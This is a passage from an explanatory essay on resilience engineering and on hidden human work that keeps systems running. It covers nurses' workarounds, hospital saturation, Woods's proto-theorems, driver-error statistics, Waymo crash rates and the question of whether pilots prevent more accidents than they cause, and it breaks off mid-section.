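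Sometimes a workaround makes the original problem worse. Staff in Koppel's study who had seen batteries fail began charging them continually, which wore them out faster. One hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines. In the video lecture *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods says more generally that adaptations keep a system working but can make it more brittle later if nobody manages them.

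Because of these trade-offs, a blanket ban on workarounds is a poor solution. A ban might have stopped nurses from scanning doorjambs, but it might also have delayed treatment for the man with chest pain. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the official procedure easier than the workaround. In the chest-pain case, the software could have let the nurse record an urgent dose before the pharmacist approved it, and the developers were planning such a feature.

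### Keeping websites running

Software engineers do similar work on a larger scale. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents in which engineers had prevented an outage. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* is the report of that meeting.

In one incident, engineers who wanted to set up a single test server accidentally sent incompatible web-server software to several hundred machines. The machines updated in stages, so the site slowed gradually while the team worked out how many servers it could do without. Some of the monitoring tools also failed because they depended on the same software. The engineers soon found that restarting the web software worked, but they needed several hours to clear up all the effects.

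The engineers were also lucky that the automatic updater was broken on a few servers. Those servers kept running the old version, so the site survived. A manager who saw only that the site had stayed up might have credited its design and missed the part played by the engineers and the broken updater.

In another incident, a program was recording engineers' commands for audits and later reviews when a logging system stalled. Every command they typed then hung until the program stopped trying to save it.

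SNAFUcatchers claim that without engineers' constant effort, internet platforms would stop working, "many in days, most in weeks, all within a year". This is an informed judgment, but nobody tested it. The companies at the workshop also chose their own cases, all of which were successful rescues, so the workshop can't show how often rescues fail.

### When users don't notice their own work

So far, this work has been hidden mainly from managers, designers or customers. People who use AI tools may also misjudge how much work they do themselves.

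In a 2025 field experiment, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterward that it had made them about 20 percent faster. They had accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent part of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code.

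A manager who surveyed these programmers would have concluded that the AI saved time. The sample was only sixteen people, and the slowdown may well have disappeared because current tools are much better. But the programmers' mistaken estimates are a good reason to time work with and without a tool instead of asking users how much it helps.

### Counting what leaves no trace

One direct way to find hidden work is to measure $E$ in the equation for $V$ before anyone fixes anything. The invoice manager could save 200 invoices exactly as the software produced them and have someone check them. About 10 would be wrong. She could then test $C$ by adding a known number of mistakes to a practice batch and counting how many the clerks catch in a day.

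A company could do much the same with an AI tool by comparing the tool's drafts with the versions staff send out. The edits would only imperfectly measure the staff's work, though, because some are matters of taste, and an employee might spend an hour checking a contract that needs no edits.

Hospitals can't let a wrong dose reach a patient just to learn whether a nurse was needed to stop it. Patterson and colleagues instead recommend watching work before and after a new technology arrives, while people are still adjusting to it. This can reveal habits that later become too smooth to notice. But in their own study, all the observations made before the software arrived came from one hospital, so some of the differences they saw could have been due to the hospitals rather than the software.

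Using several methods helps because each misses different things. Suppose an observer sees 12 workarounds on a ward, the computer log indicates 10, and four are on both lists. The observer caught four of the log's 10, or 40 percent. If she caught 40 percent of all the workarounds, there were 30:

$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

The two lists contain 18 different workarounds, and a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives about 12 more that are on neither list. This estimate will be too low if the observer tends to miss the same workarounds that the log misses, as might happen if nurses hide them on purpose.

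Many nurses don't hide their workarounds. Koppel and colleagues wrote that workarounds were "neither rare nor secret", since hospital committees discussed them regularly and the manufacturers knew about many of them. In such hospitals, the easiest way to find this work may be to ask the people who do it. But none of these studies traced a staffing cut to a manager who had mistaken people's work for the tool's. That link is plausible but still needs evidence from budgets and staffing records.

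Measuring this work can also make it harder to see. Patterson's team promised the nurses that managers would not receive anything that could get the nurses punished. Several nurses already worried that the new electronic records would make it easy to compare how punctually each of them gave drugs. If a hospital disciplines nurses for overrides, they have a reason to scan the copy on the doorjamb instead, and the override rate will fall.

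## What does resilience engineering say lets a system stretch past its limits?

The nurses and clerks can make up for a machine's shortfalls only while they have time to spare. Resilience engineers study what a system can draw on when that time runs out, and how an organization can make sure those resources will be available. Their most ambitious answer is a theory that David Woods published in 2018, which builds on his 2015 distinction between four meanings of "resilience".

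### One word, four meanings

By 2015 the idea of resilience had become "hyper-popular", according to Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, which sorts its technical uses into four groups. The heated building can illustrate each one:

| Meaning | In the heated building |
|---|---|
| Rebound | The boiler breaks, an engineer repairs it, and the rooms return to 20 degrees |
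| Robustness | The owner installs a boiler big enough for the coldest night on record |
| Graceful extensibility | The gas supply fails, and the caretaker closes half the rooms and carries in electric heaters |
| Sustained adaptability | The building stays warm through decades of new tenants, fuels and weather because its owners can keep changing how they heat it |

The distinction matters because a system can be good at one of these and bad at another, and spending on one can weaken another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make recovery harder. A utility would prefer composite poles if it counted how many fell, but might prefer wood if it timed its repairs.

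In slides also titled *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods associates rebound and robustness with linear systems, whose output changes in proportion to their input, and the other two meanings with adaptive systems. Rebound requires a normal state to return to and robustness requires a list of disturbances to withstand, but a system facing a surprise may have neither.

Sustained adaptability is the hardest of the four to picture. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a post on a software engineer's blog, highlights Woods's requirement that a unit be able to "adjust how it adapts". The caretaker adapts when he carries in the heaters, while the owner adjusts how the building adapts if she gives him a budget to buy heaters without asking her first.

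### Two assumptions and ten proto-theorems

The 2018 theory starts by assuming that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* concedes that these assumptions sound banal, but argues that designers ignore them whenever they promise to build the next system properly. The designers will be short of time and people again, and the next system will also change in ways they didn't foresee.

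The theory is about "units of adaptive behavior", meaning anything that can adjust how it works to fit its circumstances. A nurse is a unit, and so are her ward and her hospital. Woods derives ten statements about such units, which he calls proto-theorems. Here they are in plain words, based on the account in Moerman (2022):

| Group | Proto-theorems |
|---|---|
| Managing the risk of saturation | 1. Every unit has a limited range of responses.<br>2. Some events will fall outside that range.<br>3. Every unit therefore needs a way to extend its range when it is close to running out. |
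| Networks of units | 4. No unit can extend itself far enough alone, so units have to coordinate.<br>5. Neighbors can share a struggling unit's risk or add to it.<br>6. Pressure from other units changes how each unit balances its goals. |
| Outmaneuvering constraints | 7. Working well on ordinary days and stretching on bad ones are separate abilities, and each limits the other.<br>8. No position in the network is best for everything.<br>9. Each position gives a partial view, which people can improve by comparing it with other views.<br>10. Units usually misjudge their own capacity, and correcting this takes constant effort. |

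The first group is about one unit's reserve, which for a hospital ward is mostly empty beds and nurses' spare time. A good manager compares this reserve with the patients likely to arrive and calls in more staff before it runs out.

The second group is about how neighboring units affect each other's room to adapt. A ward gains room if the ward next door takes two of its patients, but it loses room and may have to delay other work if that ward sends over two of its own.

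The third group explains why this is hard to manage. A hospital that fills every bed looks efficient on an ordinary day but has no room when more patients than usual arrive. The head nurse sees the shortage of beds, while the finance director sees the cost of empty ones. Either may be wrong about how many extra patients the hospital could take.

### Why one unit is never enough

Most of the theory's practical advice depends on the fourth proto-theorem. The premise is that a unit has finite resources, so it can respond to only a limited range of events. Because conditions keep changing, an event outside that range will eventually occur. The unit may stretch, perhaps by calling in off-duty nurses, but stretching uses finite resources too. A large enough event will exceed even the extended range, and further help must then come from outside the unit. *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*,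 a set of slides by Woods, adds that pressure to work faster and more cheaply also limits how much a unit can stretch.

The argument has a gap, because change can continue forever within a fixed range. The temperature outside a building never stops changing, but it might stay between −20 and 40 degrees for as long as the building stands. The proof needs the stronger premise that change will eventually exceed any range a unit has the resources to handle.

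*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) gives a reason to believe this about human organizations. Success leads to growth, growth draws in more players who depend on one another, and leaders use each improvement to do more. This is plausible for an internet company or a hospital, but it is a claim about how people behave and doesn't follow from the two assumptions.

The argument also applies to networks, because a network has finite resources and so cannot have enough capacity for every event. Its members can still borrow from each other when they run short at different times.

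Suppose two intensive care units have 10 beds each. On 80 percent of days a unit needs 8 beds, and on the other 20 percent it needs 12. Alone, each unit is short on 20 percent of days. If they share their 20 beds, one surge needs 12 + 8 = 20, which just fits. They run short only if both surge on the same day. If the surges are independent, the chance of that is:

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

Sharing therefore cuts the days with a shortage from 20 percent to 4 percent without adding beds. But if every surge comes from a flu epidemic that hits both units together, they are short on 20 percent of days whether they share or not. Waymo's remote staff had this problem in San Francisco, when a blackout triggered help requests from hundreds of cars at once.

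### When a hospital fills up

The best-known account of this kind of saturation in hospitals is *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005). The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. Operators can manage a boiler while it holds both steam and water, but if it goes solid, its behavior changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control.

In one case, a surgical team was finishing a routine operation on patient A, but the recovery room was full. Patient B was there instead of in intensive care because patient C, who was well enough for an ordinary ward, still occupied the bed B needed. Patient C could not move because patient D still occupied the ward bed. Patient D was ready to go home, but the relative picking him up was late, and that delay was holding up the operating room.

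In a hospital with some slack, nobody outside patient D's ward would have noticed the delay. Cook and Rasmussen call such a hospital loosely coupled, because each unit can handle its own problems. Better management and information systems had let this hospital use its beds more efficiently, which removed the slack. Once every unit was full, a small event in one could stop work in another.

The staff adapted by matching the expected end of each operation to an expected discharge, and senior managers began deciding individual transfers. The hospital also created a nursing post to allocate beds centrally. It still stayed full for about five weeks.

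Another case shows how quickly an adaptation can use up the spare capacity it creates. Starting operations before an intensive care bed was free had once been a way to stretch capacity, but staff came to do it routinely, assuming a bed would soon open. That left no margin for surprises. One day the patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse. The team had already anesthetized the next patient and had to cancel the surgery.

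Stretching can also shift the risk to someone else. Doctors call it "bumping" when a full unit makes room for a sicker patient by discharging one who has not completely recovered. Reader interviewed intensive care doctors about such decisions, using invented cases, and points out that doctors often can't be sure any option is entirely safe.

Cook and Rasmussen argued that a full hospital makes accidents more likely, but said there were few research results and no good way to measure the condition. Relias Media's *ICU Bed Availability Appears to Influence Goals of Care* reports some reassuring results from a later study. Hospital mortality stayed between 32.1 and 34.7 percent however many intensive care beds were free, with no statistically significant difference. However, how often patients had their goals of care revised did change with the number of free beds.

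This is compatible with the case studies, because an intensive care unit can be full while the rest of the hospital has room. It does show that one unit can be saturated without more patients dying. We can't tell from the mortality figures whether that is because the danger was small or because the staff handled it well.

### Cross-purposes and outdated plans

A hospital can run out of capacity through decompensation, as a controller does when a disturbance grows too large for it to counter. Woods describes two other ways adaptive systems can break down.

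People work at cross-purposes when each group does what makes sense locally but the combined result is worse for everyone. In the full hospital, some doctors kept a patient who was ready to leave in an intensive care bed to save it for their own next surgical patient. Staff could also keep a new patient out by saying that a bed was still being cleaned. Each trick protected one unit but helped keep the hospital full. In city firefighting, crews with hoses on opposite sides of a fire can make it more dangerous for each other (Woods, 2019).

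Organizations can also keep using an approach after it stops working. A National Academies workshop summary attributes this to the difficulty of learning how to adapt when events challenge a plan. People may be working hard and coordinating well on the wrong thing.

The Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels, suffered from both problems. Moerman found that the manufacturer mainly wanted to deliver trains, while the railways needed its help to fix them. The Dutch government wanted both high financial returns and punctual trains from the railway it owned. The strategy was set in legal agreements that were difficult to change. Service began in winter, on December 9, 2012, despite technical failures during trials and without a proper fallback. On January 17, 2013, after ice had caused one train to lose a base plate, the operator withdrew all the trains.

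Woods matches each kind of breakdown with a skill that offsets it. Anticipating problems protects against decompensation, coordinating protects against working at cross-purposes, and learning before an accident protects against relying on outdated approaches.

### Hollnagel's four potentials

Erik Hollnagel, who co-edited the field's first book with Woods, made a similar list of what a resilient organization has to be able to do. *Resilience times four* (2015) gives the four abilities as responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning.

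A hospital responds well if it can treat 30 people from a bus crash. It monitors well if it knows how many beds are free and how tired its nurses are. To anticipate, it has to look further ahead, for example at how a new housing development will affect demand in five years. To learn, it has to study its surges, including the ones it handled well.

Woods's version of the list in *Resilience is a Verb*, which he credits to Hollnagel, replaces monitoring with synchronizing, or adjusting how different roles work together. The difference is important because a ward could monitor its own beds perfectly and still hide one from the ward next door.

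Organizations can assess the four potentials with Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid, a set of questions about each potential, such as which events the organization has prepared for and how long it could keep up its response. Staff rate the answers, producing a profile that managers can compare with last year's. The grid is inexpensive to use, and it gets people to discuss things they might otherwise take for granted.

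But the ratings are opinions, and the tenth proto-theorem predicts that people will misjudge their own capacity. If the theory is right, the questionnaire is least reliable where it matters most. A ward can reduce this problem by predicting its capacity and then testing the prediction in a drill. If the staff think they could take 12 extra patients but a realistic drill shows they can manage only seven, the hospital learns the ward's capacity and how far the staff overestimated it.

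### Reserves, authority and drills

The simplest advice is to keep something in reserve and ask for help early. Fire commanders try to keep at least one crew free, and Woods says that a commander who asks for help only once the need is definite has asked too late.

For example, a fire commander might have eight crews, with reinforcements 20 minutes away, at a fire where the number of crews needed doubles every 10 minutes. If she calls for help when the fire needs all eight, it will need 32 by the time help arrives. For help to arrive when the fire needs eight, she must call when it needs only two. She will look overcautious on most days, because most small fires don't keep doubling.

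A reserve also costs money every day. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged that running a hospital completely full can pay well, because it spreads the fixed costs over more patients. Anyone arguing for empty beds therefore has to weigh their value in a rare surge against the regular saving from filling them.

Another practice is to give the people closest to an event the authority to act, which Woods calls initiative. Staff who fear punishment for leaving the plan may follow it even when it no longer fits, but if everyone acts alone, they end up working against each other.

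He pairs initiative with reciprocity, in which one unit gives up some of its resources to help another and trusts that the other will return the favor. Managers can easily discourage this. For example, a ward that lends a nurse will treat fewer of its own patients that day, so a manager who judges each ward by its own figures penalizes it for helping.

*Resilience and Resilience Engineering in Health Care* (Fairbanks, Wears and colleagues, 2014) recounts how operators took batteries from vehicles on the site to power control room instruments during the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011. Their initiative was striking, but it could not prevent three reactors from melting down.

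Web companies go further and cause small failures on purpose, sometimes during important periods of operation. Engineers might switch off a server that customers are using and practice recovering from the loss. Afterward they review what happened in detail, without blaming anyone. According to Woods, they expect the next real failure to differ from the last, so they try to develop general skills, such as recognizing an anomaly and deciding which functions to save.

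The evidence for these practices is uneven. In *Emergency Department Crowding*, Morrison and Wears used a simulation to show that an emergency department could become more resilient if bed limits were looser or staff could cope better with the load, but this result depends on the simulation's assumptions. In *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, Morrison then observed resident doctors dealing with several acute patients at once and found that they regularly improvised. This supports the claim that people stretch the system, but it doesn't support any particular way of helping them do it.

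Formal reviewers have been more cautious. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* makes no recommendation for or against setting aside overflow areas outside intensive care during a surge, or moving patients to other hospitals when beds are short, citing insufficient evidence in both cases. Controlled trials are hard to run during a disaster, so we can infer little from the lack of evidence about whether these measures work, but a hospital that adopts them is relying on judgment.

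### Is the theory testable?

Some of the proto-theorems seem to be true by definition. The theory defines a surprise as an event that falls near or outside a unit's limits, so the claim that surprises challenge those limits follows from the definition. Woods's technical definition of brittleness creates a similar problem, because it rules out a brittle system with plenty of graceful extensibility.

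Ashby's law is also true by definition, but it is still useful because engineers can apply it by counting responses and disturbances, which gives them a number. Managers can use the proto-theorems mostly as a guide to what to look for. Only the less obvious ones make real predictions. The seventh, for example, implies that a hospital will handle surges worse as it becomes more efficient on ordinary days.

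The V250 study was a first attempt to test the theory against a case. Moerman broke the ten proto-theorems into 24 smaller patterns and compared them with 176 coded items from reports, videos and internal documents. Twenty-one patterns matched, but the study counted failures to do what the theory recommends as matches. For example, the parties' lack of mutual understanding counted in favor of the statement that people need to compare their views, and good mutual understanding would presumably have counted too.

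The three patterns that did not fully match are more informative. Two concerned capacity for maneuver, which nobody on the project had tracked, and the third concerned the distinction between ordinary and extended capacity. Both ideas are central to the theory. The study attributed the first two mismatches to the fact that capacity for maneuver can't yet be measured. Its stated limitations are that a single researcher coded the material, which risks confirmation bias, and that it did not consider rival theories.

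Choosing cases after the outcome is known creates a similar problem. Finding poor coordination in nine out of ten organizations that collapsed would mean little if nine out of ten that survived had it too. Woods partly addresses this by drawing on cases in which people stretched successfully as well as cases in which they had lost the ability to. This is better than studying accidents alone, but researchers still know the outcome of each case when they judge whether the coordination was good.

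*On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety* (Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson, 2015), a review of the safety literature, classified 41 of 61 journal papers on resilience as empirical. That is a respectable share, but the category includes case studies. The review also left out book chapters and conference papers, where much of the field's work appears.

Measurement is another weakness. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, the 2026 paper on reliability and resilience, lists five competing definitions and calls resilience poorly defined and difficult to measure. It also points out that the ability to recover is visible only after something has failed. In *Minding the Gaps*, Nemeth, Wears and colleagues treat it as an advantage that resilience does not depend on accident counts or probability estimates. A clean record can indeed hide a brittle system, but this also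 means that critics can't use a clean record as evidence against the theory. Its supporters therefore need to offer another measurement that could count against it.

Managers raise a different objection, that surprises are too rare to deserve much money. Woods replies that as systems grow and become more interdependent, average performance improves but a larger proportion of failures are big ones. Even if this is true, the argument is weaker than it sounds, because the proportion of big failures can rise while their number falls. Suppose a company goes from 100 small failures and 10 large ones a year to 20 small and 5 large. Large failures have risen from 9 to 20 percent of the total, but there are half as many of them. The company is better off, although it now has a good reason to spend more of its safety budget on large failures.

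Bergström and colleagues cite other critics, including Andrew Hopkins, who say that the theory adds little to high reliability theory, which since the 1980s has studied organizations with unusually few accidents. Some of the vocabulary is familiar. Herrera (2016), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, describes the definition of adaptive capacity as a simple extension of an old definition of skill. The distinction between robustness and graceful extensibility seems more useful, because it stops a company from assuming that a longer list of planned responses prepares it for events that aren't on the list.

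Bergström and colleagues also found that researchers usually place resilience in individuals, whom they expect to adapt so that a risky system can keep running. Managers might then blame an exhausted nurse for not being resilient enough. They have less excuse for this under Woods's theory, in which no unit can have enough capacity alone. A nurse may run out of capacity simply because no neighboring unit had any to spare.

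Hospitals could test part of the theory without waiting for a disaster. Each morning, every ward would record its free beds, its available staff, and whether neighboring wards had agreed to help. Researchers would compare how wards coped with surges of the same size. If wards with little reserve and no help did as well as the others over several hundred surges, the first two groups of proto-theorems would be hard to defend as a guide to running a hospital.

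## Are people a hazard or a source of recovery?

Resilience engineers see people mainly as the part of a system that can adapt, but accident statistics make them look like a hazard. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) cites a 2001 estimate that human error contributes to 70 to 80 percent of civil and military aviation accidents. Uber drew the conclusion such figures suggest in 2016, when it was planning a network of air taxis and wrote that operators would want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible".

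Training can't correct every human failing. On March 24, 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked him out and set the Airbus A320's autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The autopilot worked as designed, and the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A ground-collision avoidance system like the F-16's might have saved everyone if the copilot had been unable to switch it off.

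But the captain, the person most likely to save the aircraft, spent his last minutes trying to get through the cockpit door. It stopped him because it was reinforced, as regulators had required after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep dangerous people out. Removing pilots wouldn't end deliberate harm either, because someone could still give the software commands.

### What "94 percent" measured

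The best-known figure for human error in road crashes comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Visual Expert, a consultant's website, quotes the agency's site as calling it a "tragic fact" that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", and says the site bases the case for automated vehicles on this figure.

In the underlying survey, researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, according to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018). They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", which was often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent, with 2 percent unknown. The document warns against interpreting the critical reason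 as the cause of the crash.

Suppose a driver with worn tires enters an icy bend too fast after a storm has blown down the warning sign. A researcher might record "too fast for conditions" and assign the crash to the driver. Better tires, a gritted road or a new sign might also have prevented the crash, but the 94 percent figure doesn't reflect those factors. The researchers also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed an internal fault.

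The figure doesn't measure how well people drive, either. Every car in the survey had a human driver, so a human was nearly always the last one who could have acted. If all drivers became ten times safer, the share could still be 94 percent.

The breakdown of driver-related reasons is more useful for judging automation:

| Critical reason | Share of crashes assigned to drivers |
|---|---|
| Recognition errors, such as inattention | 41% |
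| Decision errors, such as misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Performance errors, such as overcorrecting | 11% |
| Sleep and similar | 7% |
| Other | 8% |

Computers don't get sleepy or distracted, so automation might prevent the crashes caused by recognition errors and sleep. These make up 48 percent of the crashes assigned to drivers, or about 45 percent of all crashes. Automation might prevent more than that if developers make cars keep to safe speeds, or fewer if the sensors miss things that people would see. It would also cause some new crashes, which wouldn't appear in a survey of human drivers.

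### Waymo's crash record

Crash rates are much better evidence, because they include the miles that went well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. According to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

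In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published an independent check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Driverless car companies must report minor bumps that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers' in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often.

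The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small.

Injury figures are harder to compare because an empty taxi has no passenger to hurt. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66 percent of the human-driven cases, 28 percent of the driverless cases, and 44 percent of the driverless cases with passengers. Empty cars thus explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference, leaving a gap of 22 percentage points.

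The most serious crashes are still too rare to measure precisely. EVwire relays Waymo's claim that its cars had 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. Those numbers imply about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones. Even if the 48 is exactly right, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of 82 to 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

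This is strong evidence that a good automated driver can beat the average person in the places where it operates, but it doesn't show that automation in general can. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

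A crash rate also leaves out harm without a collision, such as the delay to an ambulance during San Francisco's blackout.

### Holbrook's thought experiment

NASA researchers have tried to count what pilots do right. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) retells the story of Abraham Wald, who advised the Allies in World War II to armor bombers where the returning ones had no bullet holes, because planes hit in those places hadn't come back. Civil aviation has the opposite gap in its data, because investigators study the few flights that crash and learn little from the millions that land safely.

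Holbrook's slides fill the gap with a short calculation. Airlines worldwide had 388 jet accidents in 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016. If human error played a part in 80 percent of them, that is 310 accidents. A 2013 report by a flight-deck automation working group found that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. Applying that share to the flights without an accident gives:

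| Attributed to human intervention? | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| No | 195,199,690 | 78 |

On these figures, pilots dealt successfully with a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident in which human error played a part.

Holbrook calls this a thought experiment, and it is little more than that. The top row combines managing a malfunction with making an error. Someone who took the table literally could even argue that pilots' intervention makes an accident 16 times more likely, since flights with human intervention would have 6.4 accidents per million and the others 0.4. That conclusion would be wrong too, because a malfunction can both cause an accident and give the pilots a reason to intervene.

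The more important question is how many of the 48.8 million flights would have crashed without the pilots. Many malfunctions are presumably minor. Let $q$ be the share that would have ended in an accident if nobody had acted. Pilots then prevented as many accidents as they contributed to if:

$$q = \frac{310}{48{,}799{,}922} \approx \frac{1}{157{,}000}$$

The true share is very likely higher, because these malfunctions required the crew to act. So pilots almost certainly prevent more accidents than they cause, if the alternative is today's aircraft flying with an empty cockpit.

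Proposals to replace pilots, however, also involve changing the aircraft, and the new system would handle many malfunctions itself. If it avoided all 310 accidents and added no new kinds of accident, it would reduce the total as long as fewer than one malfunction in 157,000 led to an accident. If it avoided only half of the 310, the limit would be one in 315,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 470,000 malfunctions without an accident to show that a system meets even the easier standard.

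The NASA team also looked for direct evidence of recoveries. In one survey, 92 percent of control tower staff said they showed resilience at least once a day, but this is weak evidence because few people would say they never do. Flight data are more convincing. The researchers took 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to find the conditions that usually preceded the excess speed. They then looked for flights that had met those conditions but were not too fast at 1,000 feet. On one, a pilot had reset the selected speed in time. With enough flights, researchers could use this method to count some recoveries without relying on anyone's memory.

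### Qantas 32

On November 4, 2010, an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, about four minutes after it left Singapore. Fragments of a turbine disc tore through the left wing, damaging fuel lines, hydraulics and hundreds of wires.

The aircraft's monitoring system lists each fault with a procedure for dealing with it. The crew received dozens of messages and spent about 50 minutes working through them. Much of what they did was routine, but at several points the procedures or automation were not enough:

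| What the crew had | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Procedures to correct a fuel imbalance by moving fuel between tanks | Left the fuel where it was, because the pipes might be damaged |
| Landing software that gave no result for so many faults | Removed the allowances for a wet runway, since the runway was dry, and got an answer with 100 meters to spare |
| An autopilot that kept disconnecting on the approach | Flew the last 1,000 feet by hand |
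| Fuel leaking near hot brakes, and an engine that would not shut down after landing | Kept passengers on board while firefighters worked, then used stairs instead of the escape slides |

Nobody was hurt. The crew also tested how the damaged aircraft handled before they committed to landing.

Mohrmann says that to keep control, pilots should concentrate on following procedures in situations they understand, and challenge assumptions and generate options in confusing ones. Flight 32's crew needed both approaches, since they followed most of the checklists but set aside the ones that no longer made sense. Training pilots only to avoid errors may reduce errors on ordinary flights but leave pilots less able to make such judgments when an engine bursts.

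The flight is a best case, however. Two extra captains were on board for a routine check, so the cockpit had five pilots. They had almost two hours before landing, while Flight 447's copilots had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning. Automation also helped by keeping the damaged aircraft controllable and calculating the landing distance once the crew had entered suitable inputs.

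### Two definitions of safety

The NASA work builds on Erik Hollnagel's distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, safety means the absence of accidents, and analysts try to find and remove their causes. In Safety-II, safety means that things go right, and analysts study how people adjust their everyday work to make that happen.

As a system improves, Safety-I makes it harder to measure further progress. Holbrook and colleagues note that at a fatal accident rate of one in 10 million flights, it can take up to six years to see in the statistics whether a safety measure worked. Safety-II has far more events to study, but it isn't always clear what they mean. For example, an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at US airports found that only 12.4 percent fully followed the published height and route. Some of the other crews may have deviated to avoid storms, and others through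 carelessness.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-edited resilience engineering's first book, thinks the distinction rests on a caricature of safety engineering. In her 2020 paper *Safety III*, she objected that the field has never studied only failures. Since the mid-20th century, engineers in aerospace and defense have analyzed a system's hazards before building it and designed controls to keep it safe. The Simplex architecture fits her description, since engineers can design its monitor before any accident happens.

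Holbrook's own calculation supports her, because its 20 percent figure came from studying normal flights. Airlines also send observers on normal flights to record how crews handle threats and errors.

Hollnagel's main reply to such criticism is that Safety-II was meant to complement Safety-I, not replace it, and Holbrook agrees. The NASA review shows that the complaint about data has some basis. The main US database of voluntary aviation safety reports had detailed codes for errors but only four for positive actions by controllers, such as "separated traffic". A survey of controllers suggested 16 more. The observers on ordinary flights recorded how crews responded to trouble but did not systematically record how they anticipated it.

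Leveson is therefore right about the history of engineering, and Hollnagel's complaint about what aviation's reporting systems collect is reasonable. The argument over the name Safety-I matters less than whether someone who proposes removing pilots has counted the accidents pilots prevent.

### The missing comparison

To make that count, an analyst would need to know what the automation would have done in the same situation. Each difficult event belongs in one of four groups:

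| | Automation alone would succeed | Automation alone would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person succeeds | $a$ | $b$ |
| The person fails | $c$ | $d$ |

The net benefit of having a person is $b - c$, where $b$ is the number of accidents the person prevents and $c$ is the number the person causes. Accident statistics give only $c + d$ and recovery counts give only $a + b$, so neither is enough to calculate the net benefit.

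For example, both of these airlines had 10,000 malfunctions, with 9,980 recoveries and 20 accidents:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Accidents with pilots | Accidents with automation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First airline | 9,940 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Second airline | 9,975 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

The first airline should keep its pilots, and the second would be safer without them. Their records are identical.

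Even a well-documented accident can be hard to classify, because the answer depends on which automation the analyst has in mind. Air France 447 is counted as human error in many tallies, but its autopilot had already disconnected and so could not have completed the flight alone. A different autopilot that held pitch and thrust steady for a minute might have completed it.

Simulation can fill in part of the table. In 2021, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and tested what their software would have done. This helps separate $c$ from $d$. To estimate $b$, they would also need to reconstruct cases in which a person avoided a crash, but few of those are recorded in police reports. Nurses' workarounds are also hard to count because few are recorded.

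Any comparison of people and machines also depends on who gets the hard cases. Suppose both are equally good, each crashing on one easy trip in 10,000 and one hard trip in 100. Machines make 990,000 easy trips and people make 10,000 hard ones. The machines crash 99 times and the people 100 times, so people seem 100 times as dangerous per trip.

Waymo's comparison has a milder version of this problem. The company can suspend its service when streets flood, but some people, such as nurses, still have to drive to work. Storms are probably too rare in Phoenix to explain much of a 76 percent reduction, but the figure doesn't measure how the cars would do if they had to drive through one.

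### A better average and a worse bad day

Automation can reduce accidents overall while making the hard cases more dangerous. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is hard, and an airline automates more of the routine flying:

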